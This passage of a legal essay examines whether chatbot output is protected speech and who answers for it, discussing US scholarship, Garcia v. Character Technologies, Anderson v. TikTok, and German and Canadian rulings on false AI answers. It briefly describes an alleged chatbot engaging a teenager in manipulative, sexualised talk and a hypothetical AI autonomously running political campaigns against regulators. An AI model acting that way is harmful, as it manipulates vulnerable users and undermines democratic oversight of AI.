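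Barrett also asked whether foreign control over a platform's moderation might matter, since American corporations have First Amendment rights but foreign companies located abroad do not. If protection depended only on the developer's rights, the same answer to an American user could be protected if it came from a model trained in San Francisco and unprotected if it came from one trained in Beijing. This is one reason Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, and also Barthold, put more weight on the listener's right.

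### An editor who has not read the article

An editor reads an article before printing it and can change a word or drop the piece, but a developer's staff usually see neither the question nor the answer. Volokh and his co-authors acknowledge that models generate text which the humans involved "have not necessarily written or even seen", and that the developers did not intend or contemplate some of it. They mention the legal scholar Dan Burk, who compares AI output to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, where people find a meaning that nobody put there. They think this comparison goes too far, because companies build models to produce meaningful text and train them to produce some kinds and not others. They call the question hard, and say that users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer.

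They find the developer's claim stronger when a small group, or one person, carefully tunes an existing model to express their own views. Such a model "may well be a conduit for those people's ideas". The people who tuned it are like the telegraph company's customer, so the speaker may be a deployer rather than the company that first trained the model.

CDT and EFF use *Turner*, a 1994 Supreme Court case about cable television, to answer the objection that developers don't read what their models write. Cable operators choose which channels to carry and don't control every word on them, yet the Court treated the choice as expression. CDT and EFF conclude in their brief that a speech interest doesn't require "perfect or specific control" over the final message. That argument is sound against censorship, but a cable operator doesn't say what a newsreader on one of its channels says. *Turner*,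 like the parade case, therefore doesn't show that a developer says what its model writes.

Barthold also points out that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, that no librarian knows every view in the library, and that a newspaper editor might pick an article by flipping a coin. He argues that judges shouldn't measure how much human choice lies behind an expressive product, and that some choice "even way, way up" the chain is enough.

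His examples support different conclusions. Pollock could look at the finished canvas and decide whether to show it, which a developer does not do with an answer. The library's collection is protected, but a library only distributes its books. The editor with the coin helps his side most. She didn't choose the article for what it said, and may not agree with it, but the newspaper still printed it and would have to answer for a libel. A developer that releases a model to millions of people, knowing that it will answer them without review, has made a decision a little like hers. Marsh can therefore argue that the developer published the sentence about her, whatever its training choices were meant to express.

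The free-speech group FIRE argues differently in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), also filed in *Garcia*. It relies on rulings that do not separate the making of speech from the finished product, including one that held that the First Amendment covers the act of writing or painting as well as the essay or the artwork. FIRE calls a model a "product and transmitter of its developer's expression", to which users add their own, and says that one could debate whose contribution controls the analysis. A court could leave that debate alone when deciding whether a state may ban chatbots from criticizing the government, since somebody's rights are at stake either way, but it would have to settle the debate to decide whom Marsh can sue.

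### Claiming an output and disowning it

If an output is the developer's speech when a state tries to regulate it, it should also be the developer's speech when an injured person sues. In 2024 Justice Thomas complained that online platforms took full responsibility for their sites when it brought them constitutional protection and disclaimed it when it might bring liability. The Third Circuit quoted him in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), which tried to end this inconsistency.

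Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying the "Blackout Challenge," which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued TikTok, alleging that its algorithm had put a video of the challenge on Nylah's For You Page, the feed of videos that TikTok selects for each user. She also alleged that TikTok knew the videos were spreading and was still recommending them to children. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230 because other users had made the videos.

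The Third Circuit revived *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024, eight weeks after *Moody*. Judge Shwartz reasoned that if a platform's selection of videos is its own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only from liability for information that others provide. TikTok had conceded that the complaint described an algorithm like those in *Moody*. Judge Shwartz limited the ruling to recommendations that don't depend on a specific request. If Nylah Anderson had found the video by searching for it, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content.

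She acknowledged that her holding might depart from what other appeals courts had decided before *Moody*. The Second Circuit, for example, had ruled in 2019 that arranging other people's posts by algorithm doesn't make a platform their creator. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* says the free-speech logic of *Moody* can "boomerang" on the platforms.

Critics have attacked the ruling from both sides. *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, rejects the ruling as a repeal of Section 230. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees that Section 230 should not have protected TikTok's own design but doubts the court's reasoning. Judge Matey, who wrote separately in the case, also warned against mixing constitutional and statutory language, since "speech" has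 a distinct legal meaning in each. He would have protected TikTok for hosting the videos but not for recommending them after it knew of the danger. He based that distinction partly on the telegraph cases, including *O'Brien*, which he read as excusing a company that transmitted a message without knowing it was harmful.

Shwartz's reasoning meets the demand for consistency. But if a platform that moderates by its own standards makes the result its own speech, a careful platform could be worse off than a careless one, as Prodigy was under *Stratton Oakmont*, the ruling that Section 230 was meant to undo. Huddleston (2026), in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, calls this the risk of a "new moderator's dilemma".

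AI developers have less to fear from that dilemma, since a chatbot mostly writes its own text and Section 230 was already a doubtful defence for it. Shwartz's exception for searches probably wouldn't help them. The parent in request B made a specific request, but there was no stored page about Marsh's prison sentence for the model to find. A developer that calls such an output its own speech therefore gives up a defence that would probably fail anyway. Calling it nobody's speech could be worse for the developer. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out, a company whose outputs aren't speech has neither First Amendment protection nor a basis for Section 230 immunity.

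### Protected and liable

A developer can consistently treat an output as its own speech both when claiming First Amendment protection and when facing liability. The newspaper that did not have to print a candidate's reply could still be sued for libelling him. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, applies this principle to chatbots and adds that the First Amendment doesn't protect incitement, true threats or obscenity either. Volokh, who helped write the newspaper comparison, takes the same position in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024).

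A developer could also claim its model's general character as its own speech but disown a particular mistake. It might fight a law on political neutrality by arguing that the model's slant is the developer's expression, then tell Marsh that no one intended the sentence about her. These positions are consistent, but a newspaper that prints the wrong man's photograph beside a crime story can't avoid liability by saying the picture isn't its own. The accident matters to whether the newspaper was at fault. Lyons notes that a plaintiff suing over a chatbot's output might likewise have to identify the speaker and show that the speaker was legally at fault, so the developer would not have to pay merely because the sentence was its speech.

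The newspaper reply is good enough for Marsh, whose complaint is defamation, but it does much less for people whom chatbots harm in other ways. FIRE points to a long line of decisions dismissing lawsuits against musicians, game developers, publishers and broadcasters over ideas that had allegedly hurt someone. Lyons thinks the claims in *Garcia* would probably have failed for a similar reason, because the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words, however the lawyers described it. Even Tawainna Anderson's victory may have this drawback, because the Third Circuit denied TikTok immunity by treating the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, and TikTok would begin a First Amendment defence the same way.

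The same protection would cover developers against many laws meant to make models safer. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* warns that the consequences for lawmaking could be "dire", with members of Congress already proposing safety rules for the next generation of models. Under the usual test for laws that target a message, the government must prove that it has a compelling goal and that no less restrictive law would achieve it, and few laws meet that test. Lyons expects courts to strike down most restrictions on what chatbots may tell people, including bans on messages that encourage anorexia. He thinks rules on privacy, disclosure and age checks are more likely to survive, since they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

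## The case that nobody speaks

Some scholars defend laws about chatbots against free-speech challenges by arguing that nobody speaks when a chatbot answers. Their reasons differ, so an objection can defeat one argument without defeating the others. Peter Salib says that nobody with free-speech rights communicates through a model's output. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy say that nobody knows what words a model is producing as it produces them. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison say that nobody means anything by those words.

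### A speaker with rights

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, by the law professor Salib, contrasts AI models with video games, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2011 as a way for their makers to communicate ideas. In *Papers, Please*, the player is a border guard in a totalitarian state, and the game's creator had to keep its events in line with the message. Salib thinks model developers do the opposite, because they want a system that can produce text on almost anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted to communicate anything about that insect. Similarly, Anthropic's product hasn't failed if Claude names Paul as its favourite Beatle when everyone at the company prefers George.

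In his view, post-training doesn't change this. He compares it to a mother raising her child to be kind. If the child then says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother, who can't stand Jennifer, hasn't said she loves Jennifer. The user doesn't speak either. Someone who asks a friend for a haiku about fettuccine Alfredo hasn't written the haiku, and if the haiku wrongly puts cream in the recipe, the mistake is the friend's.

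That leaves the model, which Salib is willing to call a speaker. But the Constitution doesn't protect most speakers. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, and neither did Blackie, a talking cat whose free-speech claim a federal appeals court refused to hear. Companies can't claim the protection instead, because their free-speech rights come from the people who make them up, and none of those people is speaking.

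Salib concludes that nobody with rights is speaking, which is narrower than "nobody speaks". Laws about outputs would still affect people who want to read the outputs or use them in their own writing, and the government would need a good reason for such laws, though not the compelling reason it needs to restrict protected speech.

Salib's weakest premise is that a developer speaks only if it has a particular message in mind. He wrote while *Moody* was pending, and the majority there relied on a case about a parade whose organisers had no clear theme. The premise is plausible enough for request B, since nobody at the developer had ever thought about Ellen Marsh, but much less so for a political slant or a refusal that the developer trained into the model on purpose. Salib allows that rating answers during training might be expressive, but he separates the rating from the answers that result.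 That separation is hard to accept when the rating is the reason the model refuses.

### Knowing what you said

In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) define speech as something the speaker can identify with certainty at the moment of speaking. A listener may misunderstand "I saw her duck", but the speaker knows which four words they said. Austin and Levy checked the nine most credible dictionaries from the time of the First Amendment, which defined speech as putting thoughts into words. People at that time could only talk, write or print, so they knew what they had said.

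To show where modern software fails this test, Austin and Levy invent three social networks. On MeatUp, a programmer who hates vegetables blocks any post containing the word "eggplant". PlumsUp is only for pictures of plums, and its programmer publishes any image that is at least 70 per cent purple, a rule that picks out plums 78 per cent of the time. PlumGPT's programmer instead trains a machine-learning model, which is right 88 per cent of the time.

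Austin and Levy count the feeds of MeatUp and PlumsUp as their programmers' speech, but not the feed of PlumGPT, even though it makes fewer mistakes than PlumsUp. The PlumsUp programmer wrote her rule, so she can be sure that everything she publishes is mostly purple. The PlumGPT programmer did not write the rules her model follows and can't fully explain them, so she never knows when or why a peach will get through. A language model's developer is in the same position.

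The meaning of "certainty" has changed along the way. The PlumsUp programmer doesn't know what the pictures show. Austin and Levy admit in a footnote that MeatUp's programmer doesn't know the content of the posts, and reply that most scholars think this doesn't matter. Another footnote discusses a dice game from 1792 that composed music at random. Its inventor couldn't have known which tune would come up, yet Austin and Levy would protect the tunes as his speech because he wrote the rules. So they actually require that a person wrote the rules or can explain them completely. That might be a workable line, but the old dictionaries don't support it, and people at the time already had a device, the dice game, whose maker could not identify its output in advance.

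The argument would also apply well beyond chatbots. Social media feeds and search results depend on machine learning too, so governments could regulate all of them without meeting any First Amendment test. Austin and Levy call this consequence "jarring" but accept it.

### Meaning to say it

*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that speech requires intent. The First Amendment protects a black armband worn to protest a war, but not scraps of black cloth on a factory floor. The paper argues that models can't have intent because they lack sentience and self-awareness. Developers don't intend any particular answer, and they usually say so. Google, for example, tells its business customers that Gemini's suggestions don't represent its views. The paper concludes that the output has no speaker and so isn't speech, which means users have no First Amendment right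 to receive it.

They confine this to general-purpose models, and allow that an output might be speech if a developer directed the model to produce it.

Most of their case against the model being a speaker depends on claims about what models can't do. They write that models cannot make significant innovations, have no theory of mind and know only their training text. They cite GPT-4's poor results on coding problems published after its training data ended, and add that calculators are better at maths. Much of this is out of date. Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Even in 2024, Salib thought tests had disproved the claim that models only remix their training text.

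The argument could instead rest on consciousness alone. Models may well not be conscious, but Salib points out that neuroscientists can't yet say what consciousness requires, so a court could hardly decide whether a model has it. Atkinson and his co-authors also make intent seem less important. They accept that a gorilla can communicate on purpose but say it still has no free-speech rights because it isn't human. If those rights depend on being human, the model's lack of intent is irrelevant, and their argument becomes much like Salib's.

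### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The one prominent American ruling on this question is Judge Conway's in the *Garcia* case. Sewell Setzer III, the boy who died, had had intimate and sexualised exchanges with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed a sexualised product, marketed it to minors, and released it without age checks or proper safeguards. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also described a chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

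In January 2025 Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* sets out the company's two main arguments. The first relied on the many dismissed lawsuits against media companies, including some over a minor's suicide. The second was that users had a right to receive the chatbots' words, and that Garcia would violate this right by asking a judge to order changes to how the chatbots worked.

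On May 21, 2025, Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbots' output speech "at this stage". The company had compared its chatbots to books, films and games, but she wanted to know how they were similar, and wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Courthouse News reported this as a statement that language models are not speech, which goes too far, because she could have decided differently on fuller evidence. According to Legal Newsline, she dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but the Free Speech Center reports that she let claims against Google continue.

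Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds it strange that Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, because the company was not the listener and was not clearly claiming to be the publisher. It is stranger still to recognise a right to receive the output as speech while declining to say that the output is speech. These two positions are inconsistent on Austin and Levy's view, or that of Atkinson and colleagues, because nobody can have a right to hear something that isn't speech. They are consistent on Salib's view that people can have an interest in hearing a speaker who has no rights.

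Reactions to her conclusion were divided. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it contrary to "law and logic". Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project helped to bring the case, told Columbia Journalism Review for *Does AI Have Speech Rights* that words and speech are different and that only speech deserves protection.

No higher court has decided the question. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant can't automatically appeal at once when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the order. The order is therefore one trial judge's provisional view, which other judges may follow or ignore.

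### What readers may claim

Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, argues that Conway began with the wrong question, because a person reading a chatbot's answer has a stake in it whether or not a machine can speak. His best authority is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for "communist political propaganda" from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The senders were foreign governments with doubtful rights of their own, but Justice Brennan noted that the recipients could claim rights for themselves. The court in Blackie's case denied rights to the cat but was not asked to consider the rights of people who wanted to hear him.

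Austin and Levy reply that if the government cut down a forest to build a road, nobody could sue for the right to hear the wind in the trees, because wind isn't speech. They concede that a model's output is a much closer question. Dobson Santiago would ask only whether what reached the user carried meaning. Burk's comparison with clouds and seashells implies that readers supply that meaning themselves, which is hard to believe of the sentence about Marsh. Any reader of English would take it to mean that she went to prison.

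Salib accepts that readers have rights but thinks those rights are weak when the speaker has none. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. The professors lost, even though the law was aimed at advocates of communism. He finds the same pattern in *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), where the Court let California stop journalists from choosing which prisoners to interview face to face. The law professor Cass Sunstein objects that *Mandel* depended on the government's special power over immigration. Salib answers that in 1945 a foreign union organiser living in the United States got strong protection against deportation for what he had published, so immigration alone can't explain *Mandel*.

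That is a fair answer to Sunstein, but both of Salib's cases were about meeting someone in person. Americans could still read Mandel's books, and journalists could still write to prisoners. A law that forbids a model to give an answer keeps the words themselves from the reader, which is closer to holding back the mail in *Lamont*.

The strength of the reader's right matters most when a government wants to control political answers. Salib cites *Mandel* to show that lawmakers would have wide latitude to restrict, say, instructions for chemical weapons. But the law in that case excluded people for their political doctrine, and a government that disliked a chatbot's politics could claim the same latitude. On the stricter no-speech views, it would need even less justification. Atkinson and his co-authors reply that other parts of the Constitution would still forbid arbitrary laws. They also quote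 Lawrence Lessig, who believes that machine speech may have no protection of its own, but that the government still can't ban machine-targeted advertising for Republicans and allow it for Democrats.

This would probably stop an openly partisan law. It would do less against a rule requiring chatbots to give the official account of a war or an epidemic, since the government would present it as a rule about accuracy. Salib expects courts to uphold laws against false outputs fairly easily, so long as lawmakers are evenhanded. That seems right for a false claim that a bookkeeper went to prison, but upholding such laws on disputed public questions gives a great deal of power to whoever defines falsehood.

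If readers' rights cover anything with meaning, they also cover political campaigns run by a machine, which is an awkward result. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical inventor who tells a machine to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaves it to choose the targets, write thousands of posts and test which ones spread.

### Proving that a person wrote it

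If the law protected human expression but not machine output, somebody would have to tell them apart. Branum gives the example of a state that requires a label on election messages written by machines but not on identical messages that a person wrote or adopted. A campaign volunteer tells an automated agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and posting its own messages. Nobody can tell from the posts alone whether the volunteer's one instruction makes them all human speech.

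The available tools do not establish whose speech a text is. OpenAI withdrew its detector of machine-written text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and researchers have found that such detectors wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language. Records attached to a file can show that an AI tool was used on it. A credential can show that a real person controls an account, but that person may be posting a model's words without reading them.

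So the default rule would decide many cases. If officials may treat a post that may be machine-written as unprotected until its author proves otherwise, anonymous writers would have to identify themselves to keep their rights. Branum fears that courts would allow this, because the Supreme Court recently upheld a Texas law requiring adults to prove their age before viewing sexual material. The majority treated the burden on adults as a side effect of keeping the material from children, who have no right to it. A state could defend identity checks for everyone in the same way, as a side effect of regulating machines.

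Branum's objection is stronger against a general rule than against any of the theories behind it. In *Garcia* everybody knew that a chatbot had produced the words, and in request B nobody would suspect the parent of writing the accusation. Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would decide the question in each case on evidence such as how much of the training data people wrote and how far the user's prompts shaped the result. He thinks the human link "remains unbroken" in today's chatbots. Judges could weigh such evidence in a lawsuit, but a platform sorting millions of posts could not. The link he describes also connects the output to millions of people who never heard of Marsh, so it does little to identify who accused her.

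### Speaking through a machine

Philosophers have approached the problem through assertion, the act of putting something forward as true. Even if Butlin and Viebahn are right that a model can't do this, someone might assert something through one, as a government does when its press secretary reads out a statement. Philosophers call this proxy assertion.

The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay *Footing* (1979) divides the speaker into an animator, who voices the words; an author, who chooses them; and a principal, whose position they express and who is committed to them. One person usually fills all three roles, but in a president's speech, a speechwriter may be the author and an interpreter the animator. Western Union's operators were animators, and their customers were both authors and principals.

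In request A, the user is still the author and principal, and the model is mostly the animator. In request C, the model is the author of the forged invoices, but the user becomes the principal by sending the story to anyone as true. In request B, the model is both animator and author, and there is no obvious principal. The view that nobody speaks may be most accurate when put this way, since the sentence about Marsh has the form of an accusation but no one is committed to it.

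The philosopher Philip Nickel argued in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) that a text-generating system can be the author of original messages, and that law or convention can make someone else responsible for them, as with a proxy. But a proxy has to be appointed. A press secretary commits her government even when she makes a mistake, because it appointed her to speak for it. A developer that offers a general-purpose chatbot and disowns its views has arguably made no such appointment. That is much harder to argue for a business that puts the same chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about its prices.

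### Who answers when nobody speaks

Even if an AI model's output has no principal, someone may still have to pay for the harm it causes. Atkinson and his co-authors list smoke detectors among the things that transmit information without speaking. If a detector fails to sound during a fire, its maker may still have to compensate the family. They are also right that Ford isn't responsible for everything people do with its cars, but it is responsible for defective brakes.

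Garcia's lawsuit went forward on this basis. Conway treated the chatbot as a product for the defective design and failure to warn claims, without deciding whether it was a product in general. Dobson Santiago compares the case to *A.M. v. Omegle* (2022), in which a court allowed similar claims against a service that paired strangers for conversation and had matched a child with an adult. The alleged defect was in the matching, which happened before either user said anything.

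Design can't always be separated from words. A lawnmower without a blade guard is dangerous whatever the label says. But if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative talk, the defect is largely what the chatbot tells him, so a rule against the design is close to a rule against the words. Dobson Santiago proposes that judges ask whether a law targets the ideas or the way the system was built, but admits that the answer won't always be clear. A missing age check is an easy case, because a court can require one without reading any conversations.

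Marsh's position is different because product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage, and the harm to her was to her reputation. Her natural claim is defamation, but the no-speaker view could hurt it, since a developer might argue that nobody made a statement about her. She could answer with the rule that allows defamation claims over human error in designing or running a machine. She would have to show what the developer's staff did wrong, but not that any of them was speaking.

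## Rulings that hold companies to their models' words

In January 2026 two publishing companies in Munich were in much the same position as Ellen Marsh in request B. One runs an online bookshop called Verlagshaus24, and the other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines about technology and history. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam). Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, an AI-written summary that Google shows above the ordinary search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices.

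The publishers asked for a court order to stop Google from repeating this. On May 28 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of their request, in a ruling that depended on who had supplied the words.

### An accusation found in no source

The publishers complained about two overviews, from January 20 and 26. Together they described subscription traps, frequent name changes, demands for payment from customers who had already paid, and bills for phone calls that never took place. They also tied the publishers to other companies with bad reputations. The German publishers' and booksellers' association swore that no such tie existed, and none of the pages Google linked mentioned one. The first source in both overviews was a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the publishers.

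German law distinguishes someone whose own act causes a harm from someone who only contributes to another person's act. Courts usually put search engines in the second group. A search engine points to pages that others wrote, so it only has to act after someone tells it about an infringement that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that an AI Overview was also just an automatic display of other people's information. The Munich judges disagreed and held Google directly responsible.

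The judges first considered the form of the text. Google's AI had summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words, answering "yes" to a question that a list of links leaves open. It had also added sections on the signs of the supposed scam and on what readers should do, and none of the linked pages was arranged that way. The judges held Google responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and no one else had any influence over its algorithms.

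The judges put more weight on the invented connection. No website had made that claim, so Google could not be passing it on.

They were also concerned about leaving victims without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never accused them of anything. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, people whose cases took some investigation would have nobody to hold to account.

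The invented connection is the strongest of these reasons because it rules out both the user and the websites as the source. The argument about victims depends on it, since a person libelled by a real web page can sue whoever wrote the page. That argument is also about fairness more than authorship, and other courts have been willing to leave victims with nobody to sue. Thomas O'Brien lost to Western Union even though nobody had identified the sender of the message to Father Coughlin.

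The argument from wording is the most open to dispute, because it could apply even when the AI has invented nothing. Customers had complained about the publishers on review sites, and Google argued that the overviews partly relied on those complaints. The judges replied that Google had adopted the complaints by rewording them. On that reasoning, even an accurate summary of someone else's libel would be Google's own statement. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a German law firm's commentary, points out that search engines have long arranged and processed information automatically, and questions whether putting it into natural language should make the provider responsible.

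### Why the search-engine privilege did not apply

Google relied on a 2018 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The court had refused to make search engines check pages in advance. It reasoned that people need search engines to find their way around the internet, and that a search engine can't easily find out whether the pages it lists are true, because it has no contact with the people who wrote them.

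The Munich judges thought neither reason covered an AI Overview. Links already make the internet usable, and a summary is an added convenience. Google could also check the summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it was based on. It only had to read the law firm's article to see that it didn't mention the publishers, whereas the telephone company's managers in Bishop Anderson's case would have had to find out whether he had fathered several children.

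Google also cited a 2013 decision on autocomplete, in which the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine is responsible for its suggestions only after notice. The Munich judges replied that an autocomplete suggestion is part of a question, whereas the overview was an answer.

The judges didn't have to decide whether Google should at least have been free to wait for a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. The publishers' lawyers wrote on February 2, and Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that e-mail address. The publishers then used Google's online form. Eight days later a search still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

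Google argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered with a rule from German press law, under which a magazine is responsible for a misleading headline on its cover even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the cover. The overview was complete in itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to open every link to check it.

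Following the links would often not help a reader tell a true answer from a false one, either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis of overviews written by Gemini 3, then Google's current model, in which 91 per cent of the answers were correct. For 56 per cent of the correct answers, the linked sources did not back up what the overview stated. After the ruling, Google still maintained that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to the same article.

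### An opinion that nobody holds

The judges treated the main accusation, that the publishers were known for dubious practices, as an opinion because it mixed fact with judgment. German law protects even unfair or unreasonable opinions, so this could have protected Google. But the judges gave the opinion little weight, partly because it depended on a false connection and partly because an algorithm had produced it, so it did not express any person's conviction. They also saw Google's offer of AI search mainly as a business activity.

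So the court held Google responsible for the statement but gave the statement less protection because no person held the opinion it expressed. Justice Thomas had accused online platforms of wanting the reverse, protection without liability. The ruling combines parts of the developer-speech view and the no-speaker view, and a company has good reason to object. If Google must answer for an opinion as its own, it can fairly ask why that opinion deserves less protection than a newspaper's. The judges' answer is more convincing in the publishers' case, where the facts were false anyway, than it would be for a harsh but accurate summary of a politician's record.

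The publishers lost two of their claims. One overview had linked them to a debt collection agency, but the judges did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had not proved it false. The publishers also objected to a claim that they sold subscriptions unethically, but neither overview contained such a sentence, and a court cannot forbid a conclusion that readers draw.

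Google must pay 80 per cent of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order. It had pointed out that the disputed texts no longer appeared, and newer overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The judges still thought an order was needed, because the same algorithms might produce the accusation again and Google had not signed a binding promise to prevent it. They also refused to limit the order to Germany. The order is preliminary, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

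### Overviews that keep to their sources

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a different result on the same Google feature. A perfume company sued for trademark infringement because AI Overviews mentioned its brands while recommending cheaper "scent twins" and linking to the shops that sold them. As SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains, the company had to show that Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The judges held that Google had not, since a sensible user would see the text as a search format based on other people's websites, and Google does not sell perfume. Each statement in the overview linked to a matching search result.

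The law firm SKW Schwarz thinks the two rulings can stand together, and that seems right. A trademark case depends on whose goods a text promotes, not on who is responsible for a false accusation. The facts also differed on the point that mattered most in Munich, since the perfume texts largely kept to their sources. But the rulings do conflict over a faithful summary of a libellous page. Under the Munich judges' argument from wording, Google would have adopted the libel, while under the Berlin approach it would seem only to have reported it.

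In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business under competition law, but PPC Land reports that the court dismissed the case because the overview was not false. Later that month a Hamburg court ruled on a post by Grok's public account on X, which claimed that Campact, a German campaign group, received government money. The court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids xAI to spread the claim through that account. Grok had posted under its own name, so readers saw no other apparent author. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* reports that the group learned of the post because the exchange was publicly visible.

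Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm decisions as converging, because courts applying different statutes keep reaching the same conclusion. The Berlin ruling, which he does not discuss, suggests that the courts agree about invented claims but less about summaries.

### A chatbot at the front desk

The Hamm decision concerned a deployer, the beauty clinic company Aesthetify, run by two doctors who appear on German television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment, although neither doctor has any specialist qualification. When asked which specialist title they held, it answered "specialists in aesthetic medicine", a title that does not exist in Germany.

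In a judgment of May 12, 2026, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers of Aesthetify's chatbot were the company's own business conduct. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, with no human decision behind its answers, and that its contractor had trained it only on the company's own web pages, which did not contain the false claim. The court treated the chatbot as a technical means of talking to customers and found that the company had enough control over it. The best evidence of control was that the false answers stopped after the complaint, when Aesthetify added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist.

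The judges relied on a 2021 case about software that drew up contracts from a customer's answers. The Federal Court of Justice had treated those contracts as the work of the company behind the software. The Hamm judges admitted that people had written that software's text in advance, which might not be true of the chatbot, but they thought this made no difference because neither program needed a human to handle a query. The difference does matter to authorship, because nobody had written the chatbot's statement that Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The ruling therefore makes more sense if it is about control rather than authorship.

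The exchange also shows that one party can supply the words and another make the claim. In the first question the user had supplied the whole phrase "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", and the chatbot mainly confirmed it. In Munich the user had likewise entered the word for a scam, though Google's autocomplete had suggested it. Neither court blamed the user, which was right because someone who asks a question has not claimed that the answer is yes. The questions in the Hamm case were neutral, so the judges left open whether they would decide differently if a user had provoked a false answer with a slanted question. It is therefore somewhat unclear how they would treat a user who asks how long Marsh spent in prison. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

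DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the case with a Canadian decision from 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. It suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a page or a chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was available elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him the difference in fare.

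DLA Piper reads these two cases as a sign that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements on their own websites. But the Hamm judges also found that Aesthetify had not taken enough care, in case they were wrong about control. Anyone seriously considering cosmetic surgery would want to know whether the doctor was a specialist, so Aesthetify should have foreseen the question and tested the chatbot on it before launch. A general-purpose chatbot has no short list of obvious questions, so its developer would not have thought to test it on Ellen Marsh.

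### Is a chatbot like an employee?

One way to explain these results is to treat a company's chatbot like an employee. If a clerk at Air Canada's counter had promised Moffatt the discount, the airline could not have escaped liability by showing that it had trained the clerk properly or that no manager knew of the promise. Companies control models in a similar way, by giving instructions without choosing each sentence. They also benefit from what their chatbots do. Aesthetify used its chatbot to attract patients, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible when the chatbot misled them.

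German competition law has a rule of this kind, which makes a business answerable for its staff and contractors. The Hamm judges applied it to the firm that had set up the chatbot but not to the chatbot itself, which they treated as equipment.

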